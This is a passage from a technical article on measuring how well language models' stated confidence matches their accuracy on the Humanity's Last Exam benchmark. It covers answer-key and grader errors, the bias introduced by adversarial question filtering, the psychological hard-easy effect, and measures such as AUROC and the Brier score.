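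Much of the error remains after the repairs. GPT-5.2 still has a calibration error of 36 on the full set, down from 45, and the other models range from 32 to 63. Some of the 689 uncertain questions could also have wrong answer keys. These questions make up about 28% of the exam, so in the extreme case, correcting them could reduce GPT-5.2's error to single digits, but not Grok 4.1 Fast's. Calibration errors on the 668 accepted questions alone would be more informative, but the researchers didn't publish them.

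Some of those accepted questions may also have disputable keys. *Theoria* (2026) tests a system that checks a model's reasoning step by step and certifies only the answers that pass. On 185 of the accepted questions, it certified 105 answers, nine of which disagreed with the key. The paper counts all nine as defensible, on grounds such as a different convention or reading of the question. If so, at least nine of the 185 questions (about 5%) have a debatable key. However, the panel that reviewed the disputes included language models, so it may have the same bias towards model answers.

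### When the grader makes mistakes

Even with a perfect key, a grader can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. HLE prompts its grader, o3-mini, to compare the answer with the key without trying to solve the problem. This keeps the task simple, but the grader can't credit a right answer when the key is wrong. Scale Labs warns that another grader or prompt could give slightly different results in borderline cases, such as those that depend on how much numerical precision is required.

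Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the grader accepts a right answer and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If true accuracy is $\theta$, the expected measured accuracy is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is right answers that the grader accepts, and the second is wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Solving for true accuracy gives

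$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

provided that the grader does better than chance, so that $q_0 + q_1$ is above 1.

Suppose a model gets 2% of 2,500 questions right, and the grader judges 95% of right answers and 98% of wrong answers correctly. On average, the grader accepts 47.5 of the 50 right answers and 49 of the 2,450 wrong ones. Measured accuracy is therefore 96.5 out of 2,500, or 3.86%, almost twice the true figure, and more than half of the answers marked right are wrong. Applying the correction gives (0.0386 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 0.02, the true accuracy.

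Accepting wrong answers makes the model look less overconfident than it is. If its mean confidence is 90%, the true gap between confidence and accuracy is 88 points, but the measured gap is 86. At low accuracy, wrong answers are so common that even a small rate of false acceptances outweighs the false rejections. With this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel when true accuracy is about 29%, and above that the grader understates accuracy.

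A very low score also limits how many wrong answers the grader can have accepted. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on HLE was 2.7%, so the grader can't have wrongly accepted more than 2.7% of the model's answers. Even if every accepted answer was wrong, the true confidence gap would be only 2.7 points larger than the measured one.

False rejections have no such limit. A grader that rejected nearly every right answer could give an excellent model a score close to zero. This happened on two physics tests that use fixed rules to compare formulas. In one example from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the grader gave no credit.

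Anthropic's Fable 5 had an accuracy of 7.5% on a sample of 100 questions from PRISM-Physics, one of these tests. Its accuracy was 84.8% after the experts removed 26 faulty questions and a language model regraded the answers to the rest. The experts also reviewed 74 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and attributed 48 of the failures to the grader, 26 to the question or key, and none to the model. Grading errors on this scale could account for most of a large confidence gap, and the limit of $e$ points doesn't cover them because it holds only if the grader is faithful.

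On HLE, by contrast, the experts in the same audit blamed the grader for only four of the 98 failed physics questions. In *Theoria*, two language models that graded the same answers agreed on 184 of 185. Their agreement doesn't prove that either was right, but it suggests that language models are fairly consistent when they compare a short answer with a key. Bad keys are therefore a bigger concern on HLE than bad grading.

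#### How many answers people need to check

To use the correction, researchers need estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$, which they get by having people mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. Lee and colleagues show how uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the corrected accuracy. If people mark $m_0$ wrong answers and $m_1$ right ones, and the test has $n$ questions, the variance is approximately

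$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

At a true accuracy of 2%, the factor $\theta^2$ is 0.0004, so uncertainty about how the grader treats right answers hardly matters. Nearly all the effort should go into checking wrong answers. In the worked case, checking 100 right and 100 wrong answers gives a 95% margin of about 3 points either side of an estimate of 2%, which is too wide to be useful. Checking 100 right and 1,000 wrong answers reduces the margin to about 1.2 points.

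Lee and colleagues suggest marking a small pilot sample first, for example ten answers of each kind, and using the results to divide the remaining effort. At very low accuracy, a pilot that small would often mislead. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, there is about an 82% chance that it would make no mistakes on a sample of ten wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased even when the labelled sample and the test contain different proportions of right answers, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both. Researchers could therefore collect right answers from stronger models when the model they are testing produces too few. The error rates would differ if those answers were easier to grade, for instance because they were short numbers while the tested model wrote long formulas.

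When accuracy is close to zero, it may be simpler for people to check every answer that the grader accepted. In the worked case there are only about 97, and checking them removes all the false acceptances. If people also checked a random 300 of the roughly 2,400 rejected answers and found no correct ones, they could be 95% confident that the grader had wrongly rejected no more than about 1%. These roughly 400 checks would put true accuracy between about 1.9% and 2.9%. Because they all rely on the official key, they would not catch any errors in it.

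## Allow for how the questions were chosen

Even with correct answer keys and a careful grader, a high calibration error may mean that the model is overconfident in general, or that the exam's makers collected questions on which its confidence happened to be misplaced. HLE's organisers kept a question only if chosen models failed it, a practice called *adversarial filtering*.

### How HLE's filter worked

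Contributors submitted each question to a platform that sent it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared the responses with the contributor's answer. Phan and colleagues accepted a short-answer question only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be correct, since it might have guessed.

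The platform logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones. If a model got a question right through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change it, for example by adding answer choices. Retrying a question gives the models more chances to fail it by bad luck.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and contributors revised their questions in response. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, this left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and selected reviewers picked the best of these for a public set of 2,500 questions and a private set.

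The organisers knew that models can get a question wrong even when it doesn't test advanced knowledge, and the second-round scoring guide assigned low scores to very basic questions that models had got wrong. It also assigned lower scores to questions that one or more models had answered correctly, so the human review partly repeated the selection of questions that models failed.

### Models inside and outside the filter

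If the filter models had repeated their answers on the finished exam, they would have scored almost zero however able they were. They scored between 2.7 and 8.0%, partly because models don't always give the same answer twice. The organisers had also changed the grader from GPT-4o to o3-mini, which may have accepted some answers that GPT-4o had rejected. o1 scored highest of the four main filter models. It was also the only one run with substantial randomness in its output, which its settings required, but it may just have been the strongest model.

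The filter lowers another model's accuracy only to the extent that the model shares the filter models' mistakes. Suppose a new model is right on 70% of all the questions contributors tried and states 70% confidence each time. It will get 70% of the surviving questions right if its mistakes are unrelated to the filter models' mistakes, and none right if it fails exactly the same questions. If it matches the filter models' results on half the questions and is independent of them on the rest, it will get 35% right, and its stated confidence will be 35 points too high.

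The results on HLE's text-only questions show no sharp divide between the two groups.

| Model | In the filter? | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3 | 88 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8 | 84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4 | 80 |

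Grok 2 was not used in the filtering but did about as badly as GPT-4o. Either models of that period shared most of their mistakes, or the questions were too hard for all of them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The *Nature* table groups models by whether they were released before or after the exam, because developers of later models could have had access to the questions. This is sensible, but it doesn't show which models the filter affected most. DeepSeek R1, for example, is among the earlier models but wasn't used in the filter.

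### How a filter makes a calibrated model look overconfident

A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, using each of five confidence values equally often. The exam's makers keep only the questions it gets wrong, then retest the model on them.

| Stated confidence | Questions tried | Failed and kept | Right on the exam if it repeats its answers | Right on the exam if each attempt is a new draw |
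|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 180 | 0 | 18 |
| 30% | 200 | 140 | 0 | 42 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 0 | 42 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 170 |

Mean confidence on the 500 kept questions is 34%. If the model's confidence is spread evenly over the whole scale instead of five values, the mean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)\,dp} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

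or about 33%. Here $p$ is the stated confidence, and $1-p$ is the share of questions at that confidence that the model fails.

If the model repeats its answers, its accuracy is zero, its ECE is 33 points and its RMS calibration error is about 41 points, although it was perfectly calibrated before the filtering. If each attempt is instead an independent draw whose chance of being correct equals the stated confidence, the model is right on 70% of the kept questions where it states 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Its accuracy is then 33% and its ECE is zero.

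Real models fall between these cases. If this model repeated its answers on 90% of the kept questions and sampled new answers on the rest, its accuracy would be 3.3% and its ECE 30 points. Ding and Althoubi sampled models repeatedly and found that many wrong answers kept coming back, which suggests that models are often closer to repeating their answers.

### How much of HLE's error the filter could explain

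Filtering can't give a calibrated model just any level of confidence on the exam. If its confidence over everything contributors tried has mean $m$ and variance $v$, its mean confidence on the questions it fails is

$$m - \frac{v}{1-m}$$

The second term is never negative, so a calibrated model's average confidence is no higher on the questions it gets wrong than on the whole pool.

A calibrated model's mean confidence on the surviving questions also has an upper limit. If these questions make up a share $s$ of the pool and the model failed all of them, the limit is $1-s$, even if other models helped to choose them. For example, a calibrated model that states 90% confidence on every question fails only 10% of the pool, so it can't have failed 19%.

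About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed HLE's filter, which puts the limit on a perfectly calibrated model's mean confidence at about 81%. Han and colleagues measured a mean confidence of 93% for o1 on the exam, so the filter alone couldn't have made a perfectly calibrated model that confident.

This calculation is rough because the attempts may include repeats, and a multiple-choice question could pass the filter even if one model answered it correctly. Human reviewers also discarded most of the 13,000 questions. If they happened to keep the ones on which o1 was most confident, its mean confidence could exceed 81%, but they weren't instructed to consider confidence.

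A calibrated model would reach a mean confidence of 81% only if it stated 81% for every question and all the other models failed every question it failed. With evenly spread confidence, the mean was 33%. Filtering could explain anything from a small part of o1's gap to most of it, and the published results don't show how much.

### What the unfiltered questions would show

Running the models on a sample of all the questions contributors tried, including the rejected ones, would show how much the filter affects the results. The two models in this invented example are impossible to tell apart on the exam.

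| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on all questions tried | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on all questions tried | 80% | 30% |
| Confidence gap before filtering | 0 | 50 |
| Mean confidence on the exam | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the exam | 3% | 3% |
| Confidence gap on the exam | 77 | 77 |

Filtering produced all of model A's gap but only 27 points of model B's, as model B was already badly overconfident on the unfiltered questions. Mean confidence on those questions is 80% for both models, so it has to be compared with accuracy on the same questions to show this difference.

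A random sample of 1,000 attempts would measure accuracy to within about three percentage points. The rejected questions never went to expert review, so someone would need to check their answer keys first. Questions with wrong answer keys also pass the filter easily, which would make the filter's effect look larger than the effect of difficulty alone.

Even the unfiltered questions aren't typical of what people ask a model. Contributors competing for prize money wrote them to be difficult and could see which ones models failed. A model that is overconfident on this pool might still be well calibrated on ordinary questions.

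### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether overconfidence comes from people or from the questions researchers give them. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people become more overconfident as questions get harder but are underconfident on easier ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*.

#### Unrepresentative questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed much of the effect to how the questions were chosen. They argued that people who don't know an answer rely on cues that usually work. For instance, someone asked which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league. In what was then West Germany, that cue gave the right answer for 91% of the city pairs where it applied, so 91% confidence would be reasonable.

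The cue stops being reliable if a researcher selects pairs for which it fails. Gigerenzer and colleagues' example of a misleading question was whether New York or Rome is farther north, to which almost everyone wrongly answers New York. They found no earlier study of confidence that had drawn general-knowledge questions at random from a defined population.

They tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. One set of questions used 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The students compared every pair, 300 in all. The other set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For each question, students chose one of two answers and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

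On the general-knowledge questions, mean confidence was 66.7% and accuracy 52.9%, a gap of 13.8 points. When students said they were 100% confident, they were right 72.4% of the time. On the city questions, they were right 90.8% of the time at that confidence level, and they were not overconfident on average, as the theory had predicted.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. For the general-knowledge set, their estimates were too low by only about one question on average, although their confidence in individual answers was too high. For the city questions, they underestimated their score by about nine questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought the students expected the trick questions that tests usually contain.

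Gigerenzer (1991) argued more broadly, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, that most supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory, partly because the probability of a single case differs from a long-run frequency. This does little to help someone decide whether to trust a model's answer, because they need the stated percentage to match how often such answers are right.

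The argument about selection applies more directly to HLE. A model may rely on patterns that work for most questions, and HLE's filter may have collected the exceptions. But that filter selected for failure far more strictly than the makers of an ordinary quiz do, so we can't assume the effect is the same size as in the Konstanz experiment.

#### Random error

Another explanation doesn't depend on unrepresentative questions. One line of research had found people underconfident and another had found them overconfident, which seemed contradictory. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error in how people report well-calibrated judgments can produce both results.

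Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on half the questions and an 80% chance on the other half. It can distinguish the two halves, but a quarter of the time it reports the wrong half's probability.

- **Sorting by stated confidence:** Of the answers marked 80%, three quarters really have an 80% chance and one quarter have a 20% chance. Accuracy is 65%, so the model looks overconfident by 15 points.
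- **Sorting by true chance:** On the questions with an 80% chance, the model writes 80% three quarters of the time and 20% otherwise. Its mean confidence is 65%, so it looks underconfident by 15 points.

Across all the questions, mean confidence and accuracy are both 50%. An exam of only the hard questions would give a mean confidence of 35% and an accuracy of 20%, while an exam of only the easy ones would give 65% and 80%. This hard-easy effect appears without any general tendency to overstate confidence.

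Random error of this kind can explain only part of the calibration errors at the bottom of the HLE ranking. Even completely random percentages would give o1 a gap of only about 42 points, compared with its actual 85. To produce a gap that large, the errors would have to push its confidence towards a high number rather than the middle of the scale. This could happen if a model had learned to state 90% because it was right about 90% of the time on ordinary questions. It would be well calibrated on those questions as a whole but unable to tell when a question was much harder.

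#### How much bias remains

In 2000, Juslin, Winman and Olsson measured the hard-easy effect as the slope of a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. There is a simple reason to expect such a slope. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, while difficulty is usually 100% minus accuracy, so accuracy is part of both. If confidence rises by $b$ points for every one-point rise in accuracy, the slope is

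$$\text{slope} = 1-b$$

Overconfidence grows with difficulty unless confidence falls at least as much as accuracy does. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the mathematical conditions for this effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Seeing it in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model is unusual. The slope of overconfidence against difficulty is more useful, because it measures how far confidence fails to follow accuracy.

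Some psychologists replied that these explanations don't account for all overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that question selection couldn't fully explain it. Their result is consistent with the arithmetic of the slope, because someone can be overconfident on average and also adjust too little for difficulty.

### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without choosing questions that models fail. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, and estimates the age at which the person will die. It also states how likely its estimate is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. One question is about an American man who has lived at least 25 years.

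The researchers calculated the true probability from US Social Security life tables. Let $q_i$ be the chance that someone of the given sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, the chance of living to age $i$ is

$$S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

The chance that an estimate $k$ is within $r$ years of the true age at death is then

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

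counting only ages from $a$ upwards. Suppose this gives 30% for a model's estimate and the model stated 50% confidence. It is overconfident by 20 points on that question. There is no need for a grader to mark the estimate right or wrong, and no official answer that could be mistaken.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old. Five were marketed as reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. The other six, which they called chat models, were DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

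With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest.

The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
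|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 3.7 | 15.0 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The best possible estimates would have averaged 56.8%, so both groups were close to the maximum. They differed mainly in how well they judged their chances. Claude 3 Haiku had a slope of 0.996, meaning its confidence barely changed with difficulty. DeepSeek R1's slope was 0.053, so its confidence followed difficulty almost point for point.

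Random error around the middle of the scale can't explain the chat models' results. It would have pulled their mean confidence towards 50%, but their mean was 66.5%, about 14 points above the true average. The reasoning models had almost no overconfidence on average, so their smaller hard-easy effect is easier to explain by random error alone. Michael and colleagues consider random error the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect.

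The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning caused the improvement. The chat group included smaller and older models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower slope than Claude 4 Sonnet. Some models may also have learned the life tables during training. A language model that checked the written reasoning found strong evidence of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, 72% of DeepSeek R1's and 50% of o3's.

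When the researchers kept only responses with no such evidence, the hard-easy effect remained, with average slopes of 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. This filter left 45 or fewer responses each for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The two Claude reasoning models are a better check because they had 692 and 483 responses left. Their slopes were 0.18 and 0.26, well below those of most chat models.

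Michael and colleagues also used five existing question sets. Across all the sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. On 86 logic questions from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a mean confidence of 86%, while o3 was right 97% of the time with a mean confidence of 82%. GPT-4o therefore looked severely overconfident and o3 underconfident, though their mean confidences differed by only four points.

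LifeEval shows that models can be overconfident on hard questions even without adversarial filtering or answer-key errors. It doesn't show how much of HLE's calibration error would remain without those two factors. Five models have results on both tests, and their calibration errors differ greatly between the two.

| Model | ECE on LifeEval | RMS calibration error on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 72 |
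| o3 | 2.9 | 34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.1 | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.3 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 89 |

The difference between the two tests' formulas is far too small to explain these results. The LifeEval prompt also defines confidence as the probability of being correct and asks for an honest estimate, while HLE's prompt does neither.

Another likely reason is that difficulty is obvious on LifeEval, where guessing an age at death to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20. A question on HLE may look like many others that a model can answer, and only an expert may notice what makes it different. HLE's filter favours such questions, because a model that detected the difference would have been more likely to answer correctly, and the question would then have been less likely to get into the exam.

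## Test whether confidence tells right answers from wrong ones

If HLE's filter mostly kept questions whose difficulty didn't lower models' confidence, a model's confidence should hardly differ between its right and wrong answers. Calibration error can't test this, because when accuracy is near zero, it mostly reflects average confidence. Discrimination depends on whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it needs separate measures.

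### AUROC

The most common measure of discrimination is AUROC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, writes this as

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

where $C^+$ is the confidence of the right answer and $C^-$ that of the wrong one.

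Suppose a model gets two of ten questions right, with 95% and 80% confidence. Its eight wrong answers have confidences of 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 and 50%. That makes 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A pair scores 1 point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. The right answer at 95% is higher than seven wrong ones and ties with one, for 7.5 points. The one at 80% is higher than three and ties with one, for 3.5 points. AUROC is the total score divided by the number of pairs, which is 11/16, or about 0.69.

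Halving all ten confidences would cut the confidence gap from about 60 points to 20, but AUROC would still be 0.69 because the order stays the same. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair of right and wrong answers is tied.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For a given confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. Lowering the cut-off from 100% to zero traces the curve, and the area under it equals the chance defined above.

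When right answers are rare, a shortlist of high-confidence answers can be mostly wrong even if the AUROC is good. Suppose an exam has 80 right answers and 2,420 wrong ones, and a confidence cut-off keeps half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82 if both groups' confidences follow bell curves of equal width. The shortlist contains 40 right answers and 242 wrong ones, so only 14% of it is right, though that is over four times the exam's 3.2% accuracy.

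Discrimination at that level is fairly good for a language model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding 52% of the right answers.

AUROC can also be high because a model recognises easy questions, even if it can't judge its own answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a confidence score that depends only on how hard each question is, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.83. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) finds a similar pattern in real models that answered each question several times. A measure based on token scores ranked the right answer above the wrong one 80% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 58% of the time when they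 came from the same question. Each model answers each HLE question once, so every pair of right and wrong answers there comes from different questions.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score takes both level and order into account. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

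Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-A)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{A(1-A)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The discrimination term, which forecasters call resolution, is large when some bins are much more accurate than others. It has a minus sign because greater discrimination improves the score. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy $A$, so changing a model's confidences doesn't affect it.

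The table applies this to five invented models that each get 5% of their answers right, so the base-rate term is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for each. The skill score in the fifth column compares each model with one that always assigns 5% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.5 |
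| 0% on every answer | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every answer | 0.7225 | 0 | 0.77 | −15.2 | 0.5 |
| 15% on a fifth of answers and 2.5% on the rest, both well calibrated | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 100% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones | 0.608 | 0.0475 | 0.608 | −11.8 | 1 |

The model in the last row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its Brier score is almost as bad as that of the model that always gives 90% confidence. At this accuracy, the calibration term is far larger than any improvement in the score that discrimination can produce. Readers can therefore learn little about discrimination from a paper that reports only the total score.

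Reporting the terms separately avoids this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports them separately for its three signals with similar ECEs. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, so choosing by ECE alone would have meant choosing it over a signal with more than twice its resolution. That signal had the highest ECE of the three, though chance could explain the margin.

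### Why skill is hard to show when successes are rare

A Brier score of 0.05 sounds excellent, but at 5% accuracy a model gets it by writing 0% on every answer. The score needs a reference, and the usual one is a forecast that always states the overall accuracy. The Brier skill score is

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{A(1-A)} = \frac{\text{discrimination} - \text{calibration}}{A(1-A)}$$

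It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for the reference and negative for anything worse.

A model has positive skill only if its discrimination term exceeds its calibration term. The model in the fourth row of the table has an AUROC of 0.71 and no calibration error, but it beats the reference by only 5%. If its confidence were five percentage points too high on every answer, its calibration term would be 0.05² = 0.0025 and its skill would be zero.

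At 50% accuracy, a model with the same AUROC can misstate its confidence by much more before its skill score turns negative. Suppose a model is right on 71% of one half of its answers and 29% of the other half, and states those percentages. Its AUROC is again 0.71, but its skill score is 0.18, and a uniform error of 21 points in its stated confidence would reduce that score to zero. A negative skill score on a very hard exam is therefore weak evidence that confidence is uninformative. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the reference uses an accuracy that nobody knows until the exam is graded.

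Binning adds noise to the discrimination term too. With 25 bins of 100 answers each and 5% accuracy, chance differences between bins raise the term by about 0.0005 on average, a fifth of the well-calibrated model's 0.0025. The calibration term rises by about the same amount, so the Brier score is unaffected.

### How many right answers a test needs

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUROC. For $R$ right answers, $W$ wrong answers and an AUROC of $\theta$, it is

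$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (R-1)\left(\frac{\theta}{2-\theta}-\theta^2\right) + (W-1)\left(\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}-\theta^2\right)}{RW}}$$

The table uses it for an AUROC of 0.6. The last column extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

| Right answers | Questions | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.33–0.87 |
| 15 | 500 | 0.08 | 0.45–0.75 |
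| 50 | 500 | 0.044 | 0.51–0.69 |
| 68 | 2,500 | 0.037 | 0.53–0.67 |
| 200 | 2,500 | 0.022 | 0.56–0.64 |

When wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, the standard error of the AUROC is about $0.3/\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the number of right answers. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of right answers rather than the total number of questions. A researcher needs about 70 right answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.6 from guessing. At 3% accuracy, that takes about 2,300 questions.

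GPT-4o, with about 68 right answers on HLE, just about meets this requirement. But if another model also had 68 right answers and an AUROC of 0.65, the difference between the two models' AUROCs would be smaller than its standard error of about 0.05. On a 100-question test with five right answers, AUROC can't distinguish a good confidence signal from a misleading one. Scale Labs lists accuracy and calibration error for HLE but not AUROC, although anyone with the marked answers and confidences could calculate it.

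*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a study of 52 diagnostic cases, gives no AUROC for models with fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers. Five is a sensible minimum but still far too few for a firm conclusion. The study calculates its intervals by resampling the questions 2,000 times, which also handles the many ties in stated confidence. Repeating the exam adds less information than it seems to, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time. If the exam is repeated, resampling should draw whole questions with all their attempts.

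At low accuracy, grading errors also distort AUROC much more than they distort calibration error. In the earlier example of a model with 2% true accuracy, about half of the answers marked right were wrong. If the true AUROC is 0.80 and the wrongly accepted answers have confidence typical of wrong answers, the measured AUROC is about 0.65, although the confidence gap barely changes. This is another reason to check the accepted answers by hand.

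### HTC and the exam's base rate

An experiment on HLE shows how far calibration error can fall with little change in discrimination. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which estimates an agent's chance of success from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. It works in three stages:

1. The agent works on a task in steps, writing Python code to calculate or search the web, while the researchers record its token probabilities.
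2. A program turns each record into 48 numbers. They describe how the token probabilities change between steps, how they look at the first and last steps, how much they fluctuate, and how long the steps are.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on tasks already marked right or wrong, converts these numbers into a probability. A reduced version drops the less useful numbers and kept about eight of them on HLE.

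The researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 500 randomly chosen HLE questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. They split the questions into five groups of 100 and evaluated the method on each group after fitting it on the other four.

| Source of confidence | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.6 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities at the last step | 68.6 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
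| The same, after temperature scaling | 43.6 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HTC with all 48 numbers | 7.2 | 0.098 | 0.617 |
| HTC, reduced version | 3.1 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The reduced version of HTC removed 95% of the calibration error. But given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it gave the right one higher confidence 64% of the time, compared with 61% for stated confidence. The standard deviation across repeated runs of HTC was 0.02, which doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 500 questions.

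Most of the improvement must have come from correcting the average level of confidence. The five groups had nearly equal shares of right answers by design, so fitting on four of them gave the method a very good estimate of accuracy on the fifth. A Brier score of 0.090 with such modest discrimination and so little calibration error implies an accuracy of roughly 10%. Assigning 10% confidence to every answer would then score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so HTC's skill score was probably close to zero. With about 50 right answers, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, although the errors partly cancel when two methods are compared on the same answers.

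Temperature scaling did much worse because it pulls confidences towards 50% but can't move them past it. If a model is right 10% of the time, the ECE stays above 40 points as long as every confidence is above 50%. HTC's regression includes a constant that can lower all the estimates together.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted HTC on one test and applied it to another, which separates level from discrimination more clearly. With two of the other tests, the reduced version had almost the same AUROC on HLE as when it was fitted on HLE itself, but a much higher ECE:

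| Test used for fitting | ECE on HLE (points) | AUROC on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.1 | 0.644 |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 12.9 | 0.645 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.4 | 0.645 |

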